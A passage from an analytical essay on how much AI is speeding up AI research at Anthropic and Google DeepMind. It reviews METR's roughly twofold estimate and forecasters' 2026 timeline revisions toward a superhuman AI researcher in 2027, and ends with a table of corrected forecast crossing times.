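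METR tried to measure the effect on progress itself. Its staff examined Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main calculation used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and gave a figure of 1.9, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8.

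METR guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the overall figure falls to 1.4 times when the calculation includes other companies' models, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders can't check the rest of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

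The result surprised people who had followed the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The result also bears on an earlier dispute between Anthropic and Redwood Research. Anthropic's staff had reported in the spring that AI made them about four times as productive, and the company estimated that doubling overall progress would take an effect roughly ten times as large, or about fortyfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions whether the gain was really fourfold, and also argues that a fortyfold gain would do far more than double progress. METR's estimate supports the second point, because progress seems to have doubled within months and nobody has reported anything close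 to a fortyfold gain.

Google DeepMind gave a different account in October. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reports that the company had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. Google's internal measure of capability had risen steadily, and the company attributed one model's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment. In an interview published on 29 November, however, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

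Both accounts could be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, a company might need more and more help from AI just to keep progress steady. Or the help may have become important only in the autumn. The October report deserves more weight because it gives figures, while Kavukcuoglu didn't say how large the effect was. Both companies also have reasons to influence how investors and regulators see their progress.

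The feedback has therefore probably begun at Anthropic, but may have been small at Google until at least October. Neither company has published evidence of anything near the fivefold speed-up that *AI 2027* predicts from a superhuman coder.

### Forecasts revised during 2026

The AI Futures Project's forecasters revised their timelines repeatedly in 2026, mostly to earlier dates. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was about 65 per cent as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this figure to 75 per cent. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028, because AI was improving at long coding tasks faster than the forecasters had expected.

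By August that median was November 2027, while Lifland's was still January 2030. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, also corrected the model, which had left out the fact that a better algorithm does nothing until a company has trained a new system with it. Allowing for this made very fast takeoffs less likely.

METR's report in November had a much larger effect. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that it implied a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, about five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the group's most aggressive, the model had given this less than a 4 per cent chance. All the forecasters now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds,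 a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

To update their model, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up. In those, the median date for a superhuman researcher is February 2027. In the typical simulation, AI matches a median researcher's taste in September 2026, which implies that going from median to best takes about five months. If the simulations must also match a smaller speed-up in May 2026, they predict slower progress.

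If a model assigned a probability of under 4 per cent to what happened, the few simulations that match may do so for the wrong reasons, which would make them a poor guide to what comes next. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion. They also used simpler extrapolations, such as extending the recent rate of improvement in research taste in a straight line, which gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

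### Correcting the crossing times

A forecaster can correct the precedents for feedback in the same way that *AI 2027* converts human work into calendar time. The four well-measured cases have a centre of 6.8 years with equal weights and 4.1 years with weights that favour recent AI. Dividing by different speed-ups gives these crossing times for general AI:

| Speed-up of overall progress | Equal weights (years) | Similarity weights (years) |
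|---|---|---|
| None, as Google reported in October | 6.8 | 4.1 |
| 1.7 times throughout, from METR's estimate for Anthropic | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Rising from 1.7 to 12.5 times | 1.7 | 1.0 |

The 12.5 is half of the 25-fold speed-up that *AI 2027* assigns to a superhuman AI researcher. The 25-fold figure covers only software progress, and Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute about half of current progress to growth in training compute, which AI researchers would not speed up at first.

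Going from no feedback to strong feedback divides the estimate by four, while changing the weights divides it by less than two. A forecaster would therefore learn more from a good measurement of how much AI is speeding up its own development than from good dates for another board game. The correction is slightly too strong for the second column, which depends mostly on programming, because AI was probably helping with the research during the last months of that crossing.
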